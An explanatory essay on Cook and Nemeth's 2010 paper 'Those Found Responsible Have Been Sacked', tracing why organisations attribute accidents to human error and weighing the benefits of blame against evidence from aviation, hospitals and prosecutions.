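# Cook and Nemeth's "Those Found Responsible Have Been Sacked" (2010): why organisations keep blaming accidents on human error

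## The paper, and why "human error" explains little about accidents

"Those Found Responsible Have Been Sacked: some observations on the usefulness of error" is a short paper about accidents and blame by Richard I. Cook and Christopher P. Nemeth, published in 2010 in the journal *Cognition, Technology & Work*. After a plane crashes or a patient receives the wrong drug, the organisation often investigates, reports that the cause was human error, and announces that somebody has lost their job. Safety researchers had been pointing out for decades that such a finding explains very little about why the accident happened, but organisations kept producing it. Cook and Nemeth argue that they did so because the label is useful to them.

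Cook (1953–2022) was an anaesthetist who spent much of his career studying how accidents happen. He is probably best known for *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), a short treatise. In 2010 he was still a practising doctor. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Dekker and colleagues, 2010), which he co-wrote, lists him as an associate professor of anaesthesia and critical care at the University of Chicago and director of its Cognitive Technologies Laboratory. Nemeth came from human factors, the study of how well equipment and working conditions fit the people who use them. He had a doctorate in the subject, according to a biographical note from the bookseller Hoepli. The two had already written *What went wrong at the Beatson Oncology Centre* (2008) with the safety researcher Sidney Dekker.

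Accidents are often attributed to human error. Surveys of incidents in operating theatres put 70 to 75 percent of them down to the human element, according to Woods and colleagues, and similar surveys in aviation put more than 70 percent down to the crew. In *State of science*, a review of sixty years of research on error, Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021) give a range of 50 to 90 percent depending on the industry. The American national traffic safety agency assigns 94 percent of the country's road crashes to the driver. These percentages count how often somebody decided, after an accident, that a person's action had caused it. They don't directly measure how unreliable people are, and they can be no more accurate than the decisions they count.

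Researchers call that kind of decision an attribution. The judge picks one of many contributing factors and names it as the cause. The judge also knows the outcome, which leads to hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was and therefore to judge the people involved more harshly.

The people blamed for accidents usually work at what the field calls the sharp end, in direct contact with the hazardous process, as pilots, nurses and plant operators do. Managers, regulators, designers and suppliers are at the blunt end, where they control the resources and set the (sometimes contradictory) demands under which people at the sharp end work. Cook, David Woods and Miller used this distinction to contrast two accounts of an accident in *A Tale of Two Stories*, a 1998 report from a workshop on patient safety. The first story is the quick one, which ends with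 the error, such as a nurse misreading a label. The second story goes on to the conditions that made the misreading likely, or even reasonable.

### Where the search stops

First stories end early. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook write that investigators tend to work backwards from the accident until they reach the closest person or group who could have acted differently, and then stop. This method nearly always finds a culprit, because someone was operating the equipment. It will find one whether a cockpit was designed well or badly, so the investigator learns nothing about the quality of the design.

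Cook and Nemeth's oldest example is from 1796, when the astronomer Maskelyne dismissed his assistant Kinnebrook because Kinnebrook's observations did not match his own. Observers at the time had to combine the sound of a pendulum clock's beat with the sight of a star against a hairline in the telescope. Another astronomer, Bessel, later studied observers empirically, found that they differed widely, and developed a "personal equation" to model the differences. Maskelyne had blamed Kinnebrook for a problem that the method produced in everybody, and sacking him left the task as hard as before. Progress came from better instruments and a redesigned task.

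The wartime cockpit is a cleaner case because it includes a comparison. In 1943 the US Army Air Forces asked Alphonse Chapanis, a lieutenant and the only psychologist at Wright Field, why pilots and copilots of P-47s, B-17s and B-25s so often retracted the wheels after landing when they meant to retract the flaps. The engineering psychologist Stanley Roscoe told the story in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (1997), which Woods and colleagues quote. Chapanis noticed that the two controls were side by side and were in most cases identical switches or nearly identical levers. On the C-47 transport, the controls were apart and worked quite differently, and copilots never made the mistake. According to Read and colleagues, he fixed a small rubber wheel to the landing-gear lever and a wedge to the flap lever so that pilots could tell them apart by touch.

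This was not a controlled experiment, since a C-47 differs from a B-17 in more than two levers, and Roscoe was recalling events half a century old. Still, it is hard to see what "pilot error" could add. If carelessness were the explanation, the crews of one type of aircraft would have to have been free of carelessness about landing gear by chance.

Paul Fitts and Richard Jones followed this up in 1947, after investigators had again blamed military crashes on pilot error. The investigators had some grounds for this. As Woods and Cook reconstruct their reasoning, the aircraft was flyable, other pilots flew the same type without trouble, and the instruments showed the information the pilot needed. Fitts and Jones found that pilots misread instruments and grabbed the wrong control fairly often, especially when they were busy, and that specific features of the displays and controls accounted for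 the mistakes. Nearly all pilots, whatever their experience or skill, reported sometimes making errors with the controls.

They also found that most of these slips caused no harm. Pilots often caught them in time, and a slip that nobody caught usually led to disaster only in combination with something else. This is the strongest evidence against "human error" as an explanation, because if nearly every pilot makes the mistake and hardly any of them crash, the mistake alone cannot explain why some flights crash.

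If we look further back than the pilot for the cause of an accident, it is unclear where we should stop. The first edition of *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) opens with a parable about this problem. An operator types the wrong number and a machine blows up. Some enlightened people blame the managers and designers, who answer that they had deadlines and budgets, that they could not have known, and that their critics have the benefit of hindsight. The enlightened people do not know what to say. Much later in the book, Woods and colleagues answer that anyone who attributes error to an operator, a designer or a manager has to work out how the action made sense to that person at the time. Moving the label "error" from the sharp end to the blunt end would only produce another first story, this time about managers or designers.

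### Oxygen and the choice of a cause

Investigators who keep looking may find a dozen conditions without which the accident would not have happened, but they still have to decide which to call the cause. Woods and colleagues use an old example. When a dropped cigarette starts a fire, nobody blames the oxygen in the room, although there would have been no fire without it. If a fire breaks out in a laboratory kept free of oxygen, people do blame the oxygen. The chemistry is the same, but people are comparing the fire with a different case. An explanation usually accounts for the difference between what happened and something else that could have happened.

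The explanation for the wheels-up landings depends on what is compared. If a B-17 pilot who raised the wheels is compared with one who did not, the difference is the pilot. Comparing B-17s with C-47s instead shows a difference in the controls. Both comparisons are accurate, but only the second leads to the remedy of fitting a rubber wheel to a lever.

People in different jobs make different comparisons when they ask why an accident happened. A lawyer may want to know who has to pay, so naming a person or a firm is a sensible answer. An engineer trying to build a more reliable system needs to know what can be changed. Woods and colleagues think much of the confusion about human error comes from people using the term while asking different questions. They call the attribution of error "fundamentally a social and psychological process". This claim is less radical than it sounds, because only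 the choice of which fact to call the cause depends on who is asking. It is still a fact that the oxygen was in the laboratory and that the pilot pulled the lever.

### Spotting an error before anything has gone wrong

Even a competent observer finds it difficult to recognise an error without knowing the outcome. This weakens the defence of "human error" as a label on the grounds that errors are real events which such an observer can recognise.

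In the experiments that Woods and Cook review, two groups judge the same conduct, and the researchers vary only the outcome. In a 1991 study by Caplan, Posner and Cheney, anaesthetists consistently rated care as substandard when the patient came to harm, and rated identical care as up to standard when the outcome was neutral. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff described historical events to participants, told some of them the outcome, and asked everyone to estimate how likely the various outcomes had been. Those who knew the outcome rated it as more likely than those who did not, even when instructed to answer as if they had never heard it. Later work found that warning people about this bias did not remove it, and that people misremember what they themselves had expected.

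Woods and colleagues describe a flight simulation that shows a problem with judging error by the rulebook, the obvious alternative when knowing the outcome biases the judgment. The researchers gave each crew an underfilled fuel tank with a broken gauge, so that standard fuel management would lead to the loss of an engine. Every crew but one followed standard practice and lost the engine. In the remaining crew, the flight engineer heard that the gauge was out and switched to a non-standard arrangement just in case, and none of the later problems occurred. By the rulebook, he was the one who made an error. If he had mishandled the unfamiliar arrangement, accident investigators would very likely have called his decision an error too.

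Counting errors is no easier for a real flight from 1991, which Woods and colleagues also describe. The aircraft was climbing at night in bad weather when warnings began to appear in the cockpit. There were eventually 54, many of which conflicted with one another. The crew turned back, landed safely and got everyone off. But they had suspected an engine that was working normally, and they didn't know the aircraft was on fire until air traffic control told them on the runway, because the cockpit displays hadn't indicated a fire. The flight had at least two errors if wrong assessments count, but none if errors are judged by the outcome. If the count depends that much on the standard, accident statistics probably don't measure anything well defined.

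A better method, which Woods and colleagues recommend, is to ask what comparable practitioners would have done at each point, using people who do not know how the case ended. They accept that some actions are plainly mistaken by any standard, but argue that calling an action mistaken leaves almost everything unexplained.

Little of this was new in 2010. Chapanis had looked at the levers in 1943. Woods and colleagues complained in the 1994 edition of *Behind Human Error* that fifteen years of research had made remarkably little difference to industry and regulators, and they repeated the complaint in the second edition in 2010. Organisations may keep blaming human error partly because they don't know the research, and hindsight bias must also play a part. But hindsight bias better explains why people blame the pilot on the day of the crash than why an institution does so when it has months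 to investigate and many studies to consult. This leaves open why organisations keep using a label that explains so little.

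## What the label "human error" does for an organisation

Cook and Nemeth (2010) argue that the label persists because it benefits the people who use it. Nobody has to plan this, since a manager who sincerely believes that a nurse was careless gets much the same benefits from saying so as a manager who is covering something up.

The title echoes, presumably on purpose, the opening credits of *Monty Python and the Holy Grail* (1975). In them, a notice apologises for the faulty subtitles and says that those responsible have been sacked. The subtitles go wrong again, and another notice says that the people who did the sacking have been sacked too.

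Summaries of the paper usually list four functions of the label: a defence against entanglement, an illusion of control, a means of distancing, and a marker of a failed investigation. The cases used here to explain them come from other writers.

The word "error" can serve several purposes partly because people use it in several senses. In *The View From the Sharp End*, a review of the second edition of *Behind Human Error*, Darby (2011) describes three: the cause of a failure, the failure itself, and a departure from the correct process. The same person can slip from one meaning to another without noticing.

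The label "human error" is easy to apply. After a patient dies, the bad outcome is obvious, and an investigator can usually find a procedure that somebody did not follow. Neither fact shows that the departure from procedure explains the death. But if the report uses the word "error" for the outcome, the departure and the cause, many readers will think the investigator has found the cause.

### A defence against entanglement

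Suppose a nurse gives the wrong drug because two vials look alike. If the hospital's report names the similar vials as the cause, somebody will ask who bought them, whether staff had complained, and how many other wards stock them. A regulator or the family's lawyer may then want to see the purchasing records. If the report names the nurse's misreading as the cause, the questions are about her training and her record, not about the purchasing department, the supplier, or the managers who approved the order.

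The people who benefit are therefore at the blunt end, and they often commission or approve the report. In a passage that Darby quotes, Woods and colleagues say that a first story shows how people react to a failure "with knowledge of the outcome and as stakeholders". Even an honest investigator with a plausible culprit and a deadline has little reason to look further, for example by interviewing the purchasing department.

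In many legal systems, though, an employer has to pay for harm that its employees negligently cause at work, so a hospital that blames its nurse may still owe the family compensation. Blaming the nurse may even make the family's case easier to prove. The label probably protects the hospital better from inquiry than from damages, because it can stop a claim about one nurse from becoming a claim about how the hospital is run.

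Meanwhile, the other wards still have the vials. The hospital has avoided the questions it needed to ask to find out where the next patient is likely to get the wrong drug.

### An illusion of control

If only the nurse was at fault, the rest of the hospital is sound, and retraining or dismissing her fixes the problem. Woods and colleagues, again as Darby quotes them, call it a myth that safety means "protecting the system and stakeholders from erratic, unreliable people". The myth appeals to anyone who has to reopen the ward the next morning, because a dismissal takes effect at once and everybody can see it, while redesigning a medication system takes money and time and might not work.

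The psychologist James Reason (1997) describes how such a response can become a habit. People who face dangers they can't remove feel helpless and anxious. Writing another procedure, or blaming and retraining someone, relieves the anxiety because it lets them be seen to do something. That relief rewards the response, so people repeat it whether or not it makes another accident less likely. Reason's argument is separate from Cook and Nemeth's, but it fills a gap in theirs by explaining how a benefit to managers could keep the practice going without any of them intending it.

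The 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London is an example of the harm this label can do. A driver passed a red signal and his train collided with another. According to *human error who is to blame*, an article by Thompsons, a British law firm that acts for trade unions, drivers had already passed the same signal at red eight times in six years, and each time the finding was "driver error". Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, quoted official guidance that the fundamental failures behind accidents usually lie in an organisation's design, management and decision-making.

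Lawyers for trade unions have an obvious interest in findings that don't blame drivers. Eight incidents also do not prove that there was anything wrong with the signal, since a busy signal gives drivers more chances to pass it at red. To find out, someone would have to compare it with other signals that carry similar traffic. But this comparison only occurs to people who think of the incidents as eight events at one signal, rather than as the separate failings of individual drivers.

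Managers could also easily go on believing in a remedy that did nothing. Eight incidents in six years is one every nine months on average. If the incidents came at random and retraining the driver had no effect, the next six months would still be free of incidents about half the time. A manager who saw no incidents in the six months after retraining a driver might reasonably conclude that the retraining had worked. Fatal collisions are much rarer than passed signals, so a useless remedy adopted after a collision can look successful for years.

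Counting errors can also produce an illusion of control. Woods and colleagues observe in Darby's review that organisations want a firm definition of error because they hope to build a scorecard of their own safety. Some organisations have then changed what counts as an error because too many errors were occurring, or to prove that a new programme was working. If a hospital does this, its error rate will fall without any change in patient care.

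Darby quotes the book's complaint that organisations often write and revise procedures after accidents, using the bad outcome to specify what workers should not do. The procedures then fill up with prohibitions, each responding to one past accident, and say less about how to do the work well. A longer rulebook may reassure managers, but it also gives the next investigator more rules that somebody could have broken.

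### Distancing

A finding of human error reassures the colleagues and managers of the person blamed. They can tell themselves that she was careless or inexperienced, that they are neither, and so that the same thing would not happen to them. Cook and Woods had already written about this habit, which they called "distancing through differencing".

This is a different comfort from the illusion of control. A nurse who thinks her hospital is badly run may not believe that management has fixed anything, but still believe that she would have read the label properly. That belief lets her go on doing dangerous work without being frightened all the time. People in other organisations can get the same comfort. Staff at a hospital across town can read about the accident and decide that their own nurses are better.

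But the belief is usually false, as it would have been for nearly all of Fitts and Jones's pilots. Woods and colleagues give a general reason in another passage that Darby quotes, where they argue that what people do at work closely matches the "incentives, opportunities and demands" of the workplace, whether the result is good or bad. A colleague who works under the same demands is likely to act in much the same way, and may well have done so already without causing any harm.

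The organisation fails to learn about those uneventful days. A nurse who once picked up the wrong vial and noticed in time has little reason to report it if the last person who made that mistake was sacked for it. Dismissal also removes the person who knows most about how the accident looked to someone doing the work. Investigators may have taken a statement from that person, but they can't easily ask more questions when a later incident raises them.

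### What an outside reader can learn from the label

People outside the organisation can also take the label as a sign that an investigation has failed. If a report gives "human error" as the cause, they can guess that the investigators stopped at what Darby calls "an obvious and convenient point" and did not examine the conditions of the work.

The protection, the sense of control and the distance all require somebody to accept "human error" as an explanation. A regulator or a journalist can instead treat the label as a sign that the accident hasn't been explained. That doesn't benefit the organisation and may embarrass it, so it can't help explain why organisations keep using the label. This use is better understood as advice on how to read accident reports.

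The advice would have been useful at Ladbroke Grove, where anyone who compared the eight findings of driver error could have seen that they all concerned one signal, and asked what the investigators had found out about it. A single finding of human error is weaker evidence that an investigation stopped early. Some reports use "human error" in the summary for the press but are mostly about equipment and staffing. In others the phrase never appears, but the investigators stopped just as early, at "failure to follow procedure" or "loss of situational awareness". The wording of the conclusion only suggests where to start, so a reader has to check what the investigators looked at.

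### The case of RaDonda Vaught

In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, an American hospital nurse, gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. The website Human Factors 101 outlines what followed. The hospital sacked Vaught, and the Department of Health investigated but took no action against her or the hospital. After an anonymous complaint, another investigation found deficiencies in the hospital's systems and also led to a charge of criminal homicide against Vaught. A court found her guilty of criminally negligent homicide in 2022, and the hospital faced no disciplinary action.

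The illusion of control is the part of Cook and Nemeth's argument that best fits these events. The hospital dismissed the nurse, but investigators who came later still found deficiencies in its systems. A hospital may have proper reasons for dismissing someone after a fatal mistake, but the dismissal doesn't repair those deficiencies.

The defence against entanglement fits this case less well than the outcome suggests. The nurse was convicted and the hospital escaped discipline, as the argument would predict, but the first official investigation took no action against either of them, so it is hard to say that blaming her protected the hospital at that stage. The defence then failed in part, because the anonymous complaint brought in investigators who did examine the hospital's systems. We also can't infer motive from the sequence of events, since the hospital could have dismissed her to avoid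 scrutiny or simply because it thought she was unsafe.

Distancing largely failed, at least among nurses. Many American nurses protested against the prosecution and said they could have made the same mistake. Perhaps the severe punishment made it harder for them to think of the prosecuted nurse as unlike themselves, because it made them consider what would happen to them if they were wrong.

The case least fits the idea that blaming a person shows where an investigation stopped. The later investigation went beyond the nurse and found problems with the hospital, but the prosecution went ahead anyway. A criminal court has to decide whether one person's conduct deserves punishment, and evidence that her hospital was badly organised may be relevant to that decision but doesn't settle it. Prosecutors also don't work for the hospital and have no obvious reason to protect it. An account of how blame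 helps the organisation where the accident happened can therefore explain the sacking much more easily than the conviction.

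## How the paper extends Cook's earlier criticism of blame

For more than a decade before the 2010 paper, Cook had criticised blame mostly as a mistake. *How Complex Systems Fail* (Cook, 1998) makes eighteen short points about why hospitals, transport systems and power plants have accidents. The most important one for blame is that an accident in such a system takes several failures at once, because layers of defence, such as backup equipment, training and procedures, stop most single failures before they do harm. Cook argues that each failure behind an accident is necessary, but only the combination is sufficient.

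Suppose a patient gets the wrong drug only when a nurse misreads a label, the pharmacy has put two similar vials side by side, and the colleague who should double-check is busy elsewhere. If each happens independently on one day in a hundred, all three coincide on one day in a million. Over a million days of work across many wards, the pharmacy would put the vials together ten thousand times and one patient would come to harm, so it's easy to see why nobody worries about the vials beforehand. Halving the frequency of any one of the three failures would halve the number of accidents, so there is no arithmetical reason to call the misreading the cause rather than the vials or the busy colleague.

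Cook concludes that attributing an accident to a root cause is "fundamentally wrong", which is a stronger claim than he needs. A hospital could reasonably look for a "root cause" if it used the term to mean whichever contributor is cheapest to fix.

Cook explains in half a sentence why people look for root causes anyway. He writes that root-cause reasoning reflects "the social, cultural need to blame specific, localized forces or events for outcomes". He doesn't say where this need comes from, but in a footnote he cites Goldman's 1993 study of accidents and liability among the Huli of Papua New Guinea, and an unpublished sociology dissertation by Tasca.

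The 2010 paper can reasonably be read as developing this remark, but it also changes the idea. More or less everyone shares a cultural need, whereas the benefits Cook and Nemeth describe go to particular people, mostly those who run the organisation or work in it. A faulty valve would satisfy a need to blame "forces or events" as well as a person would, but managers who want to avoid questions about who bought the valve would much rather blame a careless operator.

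In 1998 Cook gave far more weight to hindsight bias, which he called "the primary obstacle to accident investigation" and thought affected all human judgement of past events. He also described other ways in which outsiders misjudge people at the sharp end. Operators have to maintain production and prevent accidents at the same time, but outsiders stress production while things go well and safety after something goes wrong. Every action at work is a gamble, and after an accident the gambles that failed look like blunders. A year later, Woods and Cook similarly described the idea that erratic people spoil sound systems as a widespread but mistaken belief. These accounts all explain blame as the result of errors by the people who do the blaming, which is a slightly awkward position for critics of "human error".

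Cook thinks that misunderstanding what causes accidents also leads to poor remedies. After blaming an accident on human error, organisations usually try to prevent the last action before it, perhaps with an extra lock or another signature. According to Cook, this does little good because the mix of hidden flaws in the system keeps changing and the same accident was already very unlikely to happen again. The added safeguard may even do harm by making the system more complicated and creating new ways for it to fail.

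This seems too sweeping, given that drivers kept passing the same signal at Ladbroke Grove and pilots kept pulling the wrong lever in B-17s. An exact repeat of an accident may be very unlikely even when a similar one is not. Cook's next study of blame was about two similar accidents.

### The fire at the other plant

In *Distancing Through Differencing* (2006), Cook and Woods asked why even very good organisations find it hard to learn from accidents. Their case, which Woods and colleagues also describe in detail, is a chemical fire that broke out in the clean room of a large high-technology factory during maintenance on one of the machines. Automatic systems shut off the chemicals and the fire injured nobody, but it may have cost the company more than a million dollars.

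The company had an excellent safety record and took the fire seriously. Its policy required an investigation within a few days. The investigators concentrated on the machine, the maintenance procedures and the operators. They found, for example, that the chemical lines had labels outside the machine but none inside, where maintenance took place. The company quickly corrected such faults.

As outside consultants, Cook and Woods found broader problems. Maintenance workers had to follow several checklists at once and work out for themselves how to combine them. Most procedures required two workers so that one could watch the other for mistakes. But at some steps one had to read the instructions from a computer screen while the other carried them out, and at others they had to stand on opposite sides of the machine.

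A very similar fire had happened earlier that year at a plant in another country. The company's formal report on it had been slow and incomplete, and one recommendation after the second fire was to circulate such reports faster. But the relevant people at the local plant had heard about the earlier fire informally as soon as it happened. They had reviewed it and noted that the other plant was abroad, had a slightly different model of the machine, and used different systems to contain fires. The safety staff decided that a fire like that couldn't happen at their plant. Local workers thought it showed that the workers abroad, not being American, were less skilled and less careful.

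This is the "distancing through differencing" in the chapter's title. People who concentrate on differences, real or imagined, see little to learn from somebody else's accident. Workers did the same after the local fire. Those on another shift, in the same area of the same plant, blamed the fire on the lower skill of the shift that had it. The researchers found no evidence of significant differences between shifts or countries, and one of the workers involved was among the better skilled.

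Some of the differences between the plants were real, and an organisation can't treat every accident elsewhere as a warning about itself. But nobody seems to have asked whether the differences mattered. A different containment system affects what happens after a fire starts, so it was no reason to think that a fire wouldn't start.

### From a mistake to a benefit

The subtitle of the 2006 chapter calls distancing "An Obstacle to Organizational Learning Following Accidents". The 2010 paper describes much the same behaviour, but treats distancing as one of the things that make the label "human error" useful. Cook's earlier work mostly explains blame by how people judge, since they know the outcome, look for a single cause, and underrate the difficulty of somebody else's job. The 2010 paper instead gives a functional explanation, in which blame persists because it benefits the people who keep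 it up.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If hospital managers blame nurses because hindsight bias distorts their judgment, a course about the bias could help, at least in principle. But if they do it to keep lawyers away from the purchasing records and get the ward reopened, they will still have those reasons after the course, and may just word the next report more carefully.

The persistence of blame doesn't show which explanation is right, because hindsight bias could also keep a simple mistake going for decades. But if blame were only a mistake, we would expect an organisation to welcome reviewers who don't know how the case ended. On Cook and Nemeth's account, managers have little reason to pay for reviewers who may find that the managers themselves contributed to the accident.

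The factory fire fits both accounts to some extent. The staff already knew about the foreign fire, so faster reports would only have told them sooner about something they were ready to dismiss. Taking it seriously could also have been expensive. One manager later pointed out that the strict rules for handling the flammable chemical didn't apply inside the machine. Extending them would have meant removing the chemical before maintenance began, but this preparation would have added work and cost. Workers, who earned more when output was high, said that safety came first only after accidents.

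On the other hand, Woods and colleagues report that the company eventually got past the distancing and drew wider lessons. If distancing had simply been in the company's interest, a visit from two researchers should not have been enough to end it. But by then the company had had its own fire, which made ignoring the problem look much riskier. This is also only one case, reported by the consultants who advised the company.

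If people blame others because they benefit from it, a remedy has to change what they gain or lose. Reason's 1997 book describes a scheme of this kind in a chapter called *Engineering a Safety Culture*. An American pilot who unintentionally broke a flying regulation could avoid a fine or suspension by reporting the incident to NASA within ten days. This applied only if the incident involved no crime or accident and the pilot had no violation on record in the previous five years. A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, handled the penalties. Reports rose from about 400 a month at the start to more than 2,000 a month in the mid-1990s.

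The scheme worked without anyone having to persuade pilots that blame was a mistake. It changed the incentives of people at the sharp end, who risk punishment, but did much less to change those of an airline manager who would rather blame a pilot than explain the training budget. More reports give investigators more to learn from, but they don't prove that flying became safer.

### What was already in print

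The idea that blame has benefits was not new in 2010. Reason held that blame relieves anxiety and lets people be seen to act, and he wrote in 1997 that blaming those at the sharp end "deflects blame from the organization as a whole", which is the defence against entanglement that Cook and Nemeth describe. The 2006 chapter had covered distancing, so the main benefits in their paper were all already in print. Their contribution was to put these benefits together and make them the main explanation of why the label "human error" survives.

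Reason discusses these benefits as features of bad organisational cultures, such as those where people have learned that trying to change anything is pointless. He is fairly hopeful that such cultures can be fixed, because he thinks managers can build a better one by changing everyday practices. But if Cook and Nemeth are right, the managers who would have to do this are among those who benefit from leaving things as they are. The problem also seems not to be confined to bad cultures, since the factory had good labour relations and highly motivated management.

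The second edition of *Behind Human Error*, also from 2010, makes much of the same case. In the closing chapter, Woods and colleagues say that attributing failure to human error has "many advantages", because the story is simple, comforting, politically convenient, and cheap for an organisation that only has to retrain or remove somebody. They tell readers to ask "who stands to gain" when an account stops at human error. In a chapter on accountability they go further, citing the sociologist Charles Perrow, and suggest that finding someone culpable may protect "elite interests" after an accident has exposed expensive weaknesses.

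But most of the book still treats blame as a failure to understand, as in its discussion of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The American nuclear industry had planned for large equipment failures, but the accident came from a series of small ones combined with people's mistaken assessments. Woods and colleagues call this a "fundamental surprise", Lanir's term for an event that shows people that their picture of themselves is wrong. The industry made some real improvements, such as new sensors and better guidance for operators, but then drifted back towards local technical fixes. Woods and colleagues say the label "human error" makes this retreat easy, because the response can then be limited to sanctions, retraining or a little more technology. They see what the industry was able to avoid, yet they still call its response an error, the "fundamental surprise error".

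The book therefore ends with ten steps for organisations that think they have a human error problem, including recognising that error is an attribution, escaping hindsight bias and studying how people at the sharp end do their work. A manager who blames nurses by mistake could learn a lot from these steps, but none of them is about changing what a manager gains by blaming a nurse.

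## Objections to the argument and the evidence on it

Reason, who had done as much as anyone to stop organisations from blaming accidents on human error, thought in 1997 that they had largely stopped. He wrote that investigators and organisations were now unlikely to end their search for causes at a failure at the sharp end, and that they saw unsafe acts more as consequences than as causes. If he was right, the 2010 paper explained something that had mostly stopped happening.

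### Whether investigators have moved on

Reason was writing about what he called organisational accidents, the rare disasters that happen in complex systems. Lord Cullen's inquiry into Ladbroke Grove shows that he had a point about some of them. But Read and colleagues name two later disasters in which official investigators still concentrated on the people at the controls: the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 and the derailment at Santiago de Compostela in Spain in 2013.

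Their statistics are weaker evidence. The sources behind their range of 50 to 90 percent date from 1996, 2002 and 2020, so the 1996 source is older than Reason's remark. Other people have taken the 94 percent figure for American road crashes to mean that human error caused them. That interpretation is little evidence about crashes, but it suggests that people still readily apply the label "human error".

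The recommendations hospitals make after an investigation are more informative. In the doctoral thesis *Producing effective and achievable safety strategies from adverse event investigations in healthcare* (2025), Lea reviewed eleven studies of hospitals that had investigated their own incidents. The studies covered 2,818 investigations in 171 hospitals, and Lea sorted 4,579 of the resulting recommendations by type. Training was the most common, with 1,257 recommendations. Only 17 were for more staff or a lighter workload, and 60 were for changes to the building or its layout.

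Lea also graded the recommendations on a scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. A remedy is strong on this scale if it changes the system, for example by standardising equipment, and weak if it relies on people to behave differently. Of the 3,262 recommendations that fitted the scale, 65 percent were weak and less than 7 percent were strong.

This doesn't prove that the investigators blamed anybody. A hospital might find that a ward had too few nurses and recommend training because it couldn't afford more nurses. Very few of the recommendations were openly punitive. Only 30 called for notifying or warning staff or asking them for a written reflection. Another 280, all from one study in Brazil, mentioned only counselling, which may or may not have been punitive. On this evidence, hospitals have mostly retrained the people they found responsible, though they may also discipline people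 without putting it in the report.

Lea's searches ended in January 2021, and England has since introduced a new framework for responding to patient safety incidents, so hospitals may have improved.

Prosecutors seem to have moved further away from blaming individuals than hospitals have. Griffiths's *Towards improved understandings of medical manslaughter* (2026) examined all 192 known investigations of suspected fatal gross negligence in healthcare that reached the Crown Prosecution Service, which handles prosecutions in England and Wales, between 2007 and early 2018. Prosecutors took only 12 to court. Of the 290 suspects, 54 were organisations, mostly hospitals.

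About half the cases involved a momentary mistake, often clearly linked to faults in the system, and none of these led to a prosecution. In one, a nurse forgot about a patient's allergy and gave the patient penicillin. Prosecutors dropped the case after taking into account that the ward was overcrowded and short of staff.

Griffiths had to reconstruct most of the cases from news reports, inquests and similar sources, and found almost no detail on 47 of them. She also knew which cases had gone to court when she sorted them into momentary mistakes and conscious risk-taking, and she admits that the line between the two is hazy. Knowing that somebody was prosecuted could make their conduct look more deliberate, so the way she sorted the cases may partly explain her finding that no momentary mistake went to court.

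Reason's optimism seems justified for some public inquiries and for English prosecutors, but not for hospitals that investigate themselves. This is roughly what Cook and Nemeth would predict, since prosecutors, unlike hospitals, don't have to reopen a ward or protect purchasing records.

### A benefit is not a cause

Even if organisations blame people for accidents and benefit from it, the benefit may not be why they do it.

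The philosopher Jon Elster turned this point into a test for functional explanations: they must show both that a practice benefits some group and that there is a mechanism through which the benefit keeps the practice going. According to Jackson's *Functional explanation in economics* (2002), Elster requires that the mechanism resemble natural selection and that the people involved neither intend nor recognise the benefit. Functional explanations in biology easily pass this test, because animals with better hearts leave more offspring, but Elster thinks hardly any explanations of human society do.

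Cook and Nemeth's argument partly meets Elster's requirement for a mechanism. Reason's account of how blame relieves anxiety, and so becomes a habit, provides one for the illusion of control. A possible mechanism for the defence against entanglement is that hospital managers may tend to reappoint investigators whose last report caused no trouble. After some years, the most experienced investigators would be those who end their inquiries at the nurse's error, even though nobody chose them for that reason. This would satisfy Elster, but it would need evidence that it happens.

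The explanation may often be simpler, because the hospital's managers and lawyers know how the label "human error" benefits them. Elster would then call the explanation intentional rather than functional. Other theorists whom Jackson discusses allow functional explanations where people notice a benefit only later and then keep the practice because of it. The name matters little to Cook and Nemeth's argument, since blame would persist because of its benefits either way. But whether the blame is deliberate does affect what evidence to look for. Deliberate blame might show up in emails between managers and lawyers, whereas a selection process would show up only in statistics on whom hospitals reappoint.

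Jackson also objects that blaming something else might serve the same function equally well. Bad weather or a faulty part from a supplier would also direct attention away from managers. Managers' interests therefore explain why they would like the cause to lie outside their own offices, but not why operators are so often blamed. Read and colleagues suggest that written rules make it easy to fault people at the sharp end, whereas managers and designers have more discretion, so their decisions look like reasonable compromises between competing demands.

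Some rival explanations don't involve the organisation's interests. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, tested one of them, outcome bias, which is the tendency to judge people's conduct by how things turned out. They recruited 212 people through Twitter, including members of the public, healthcare staff and 41 experts in patient safety. Each participant read about three invented incidents and the findings of an investigation. The researchers varied only whether the patient suffered little or no harm, suffered severe harm, or died.

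Participants held staff more responsible when the outcome was worse. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating rose from 2.99 when there was little or no harm to 3.25 when the patient died. Participants chose punitive recommendations 42 times after little or no harm and 67 times after a death. The experts blamed staff less than others did, but they also chose punitive recommendations more often after a death (ten experts) than after little or no harm (six).

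These participants had no hospital to protect, so people evidently blame staff more after a bad outcome even when they gain nothing by it. But the effect was only about a quarter of a point. The participants also chose much better remedies than real hospitals do, with strong remedies making up 29 percent of their choices. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they picked from a list of eight remedies that included two strong ones, and their choices had no consequences for them. Real investigators have to think of a remedy and get somebody to pay for it. Still, the participants knew the outcome too, so outcome bias alone probably can't explain why hospitals do so much worse.

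Limited time and resources could explain much of why organisations blame accidents on human error. Read and colleagues point out that simple explanations take fewer resources than deep investigations, and that a decision made years before an accident may have left no record. In the studies that Lea reviewed, investigations took from 3 to 90 hours, and some hospitals set a deadline of 30 to 60 days. In three hours, an investigator will probably identify the nurse who gave the drug but not the committee that chose the supplier.

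Organisations may also blame human error because of the law. Western criminal law focuses on individuals who failed in a duty, and investigators whose report may end up in court are likely to look for such a person too.

Read and colleagues also list the organisation's convenience as a reason for blaming human error. They say that focusing on the individual is legally desirable and lets the organisation keep its structure, culture and distribution of power as they are. This is close to Cook and Nemeth's argument, but Read and colleagues cite other authors for it and don't mention the 2010 paper. Nobody seems to have tested the 2010 paper's argument directly.

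Some of the research that Lea discusses bears on the argument. One ethnographic study found investigators trying to manage scrutiny and protect reputations, as we would expect if blame is a defence against entanglement. In an American study of intensive care, local managers said that 84 percent of the measures they had carried out made things better or much better, and that none made things worse. Yet none of the eleven studies fully reported whether the same incidents happened again. The measures may have worked, but managers with an illusion of control would give the same ratings.

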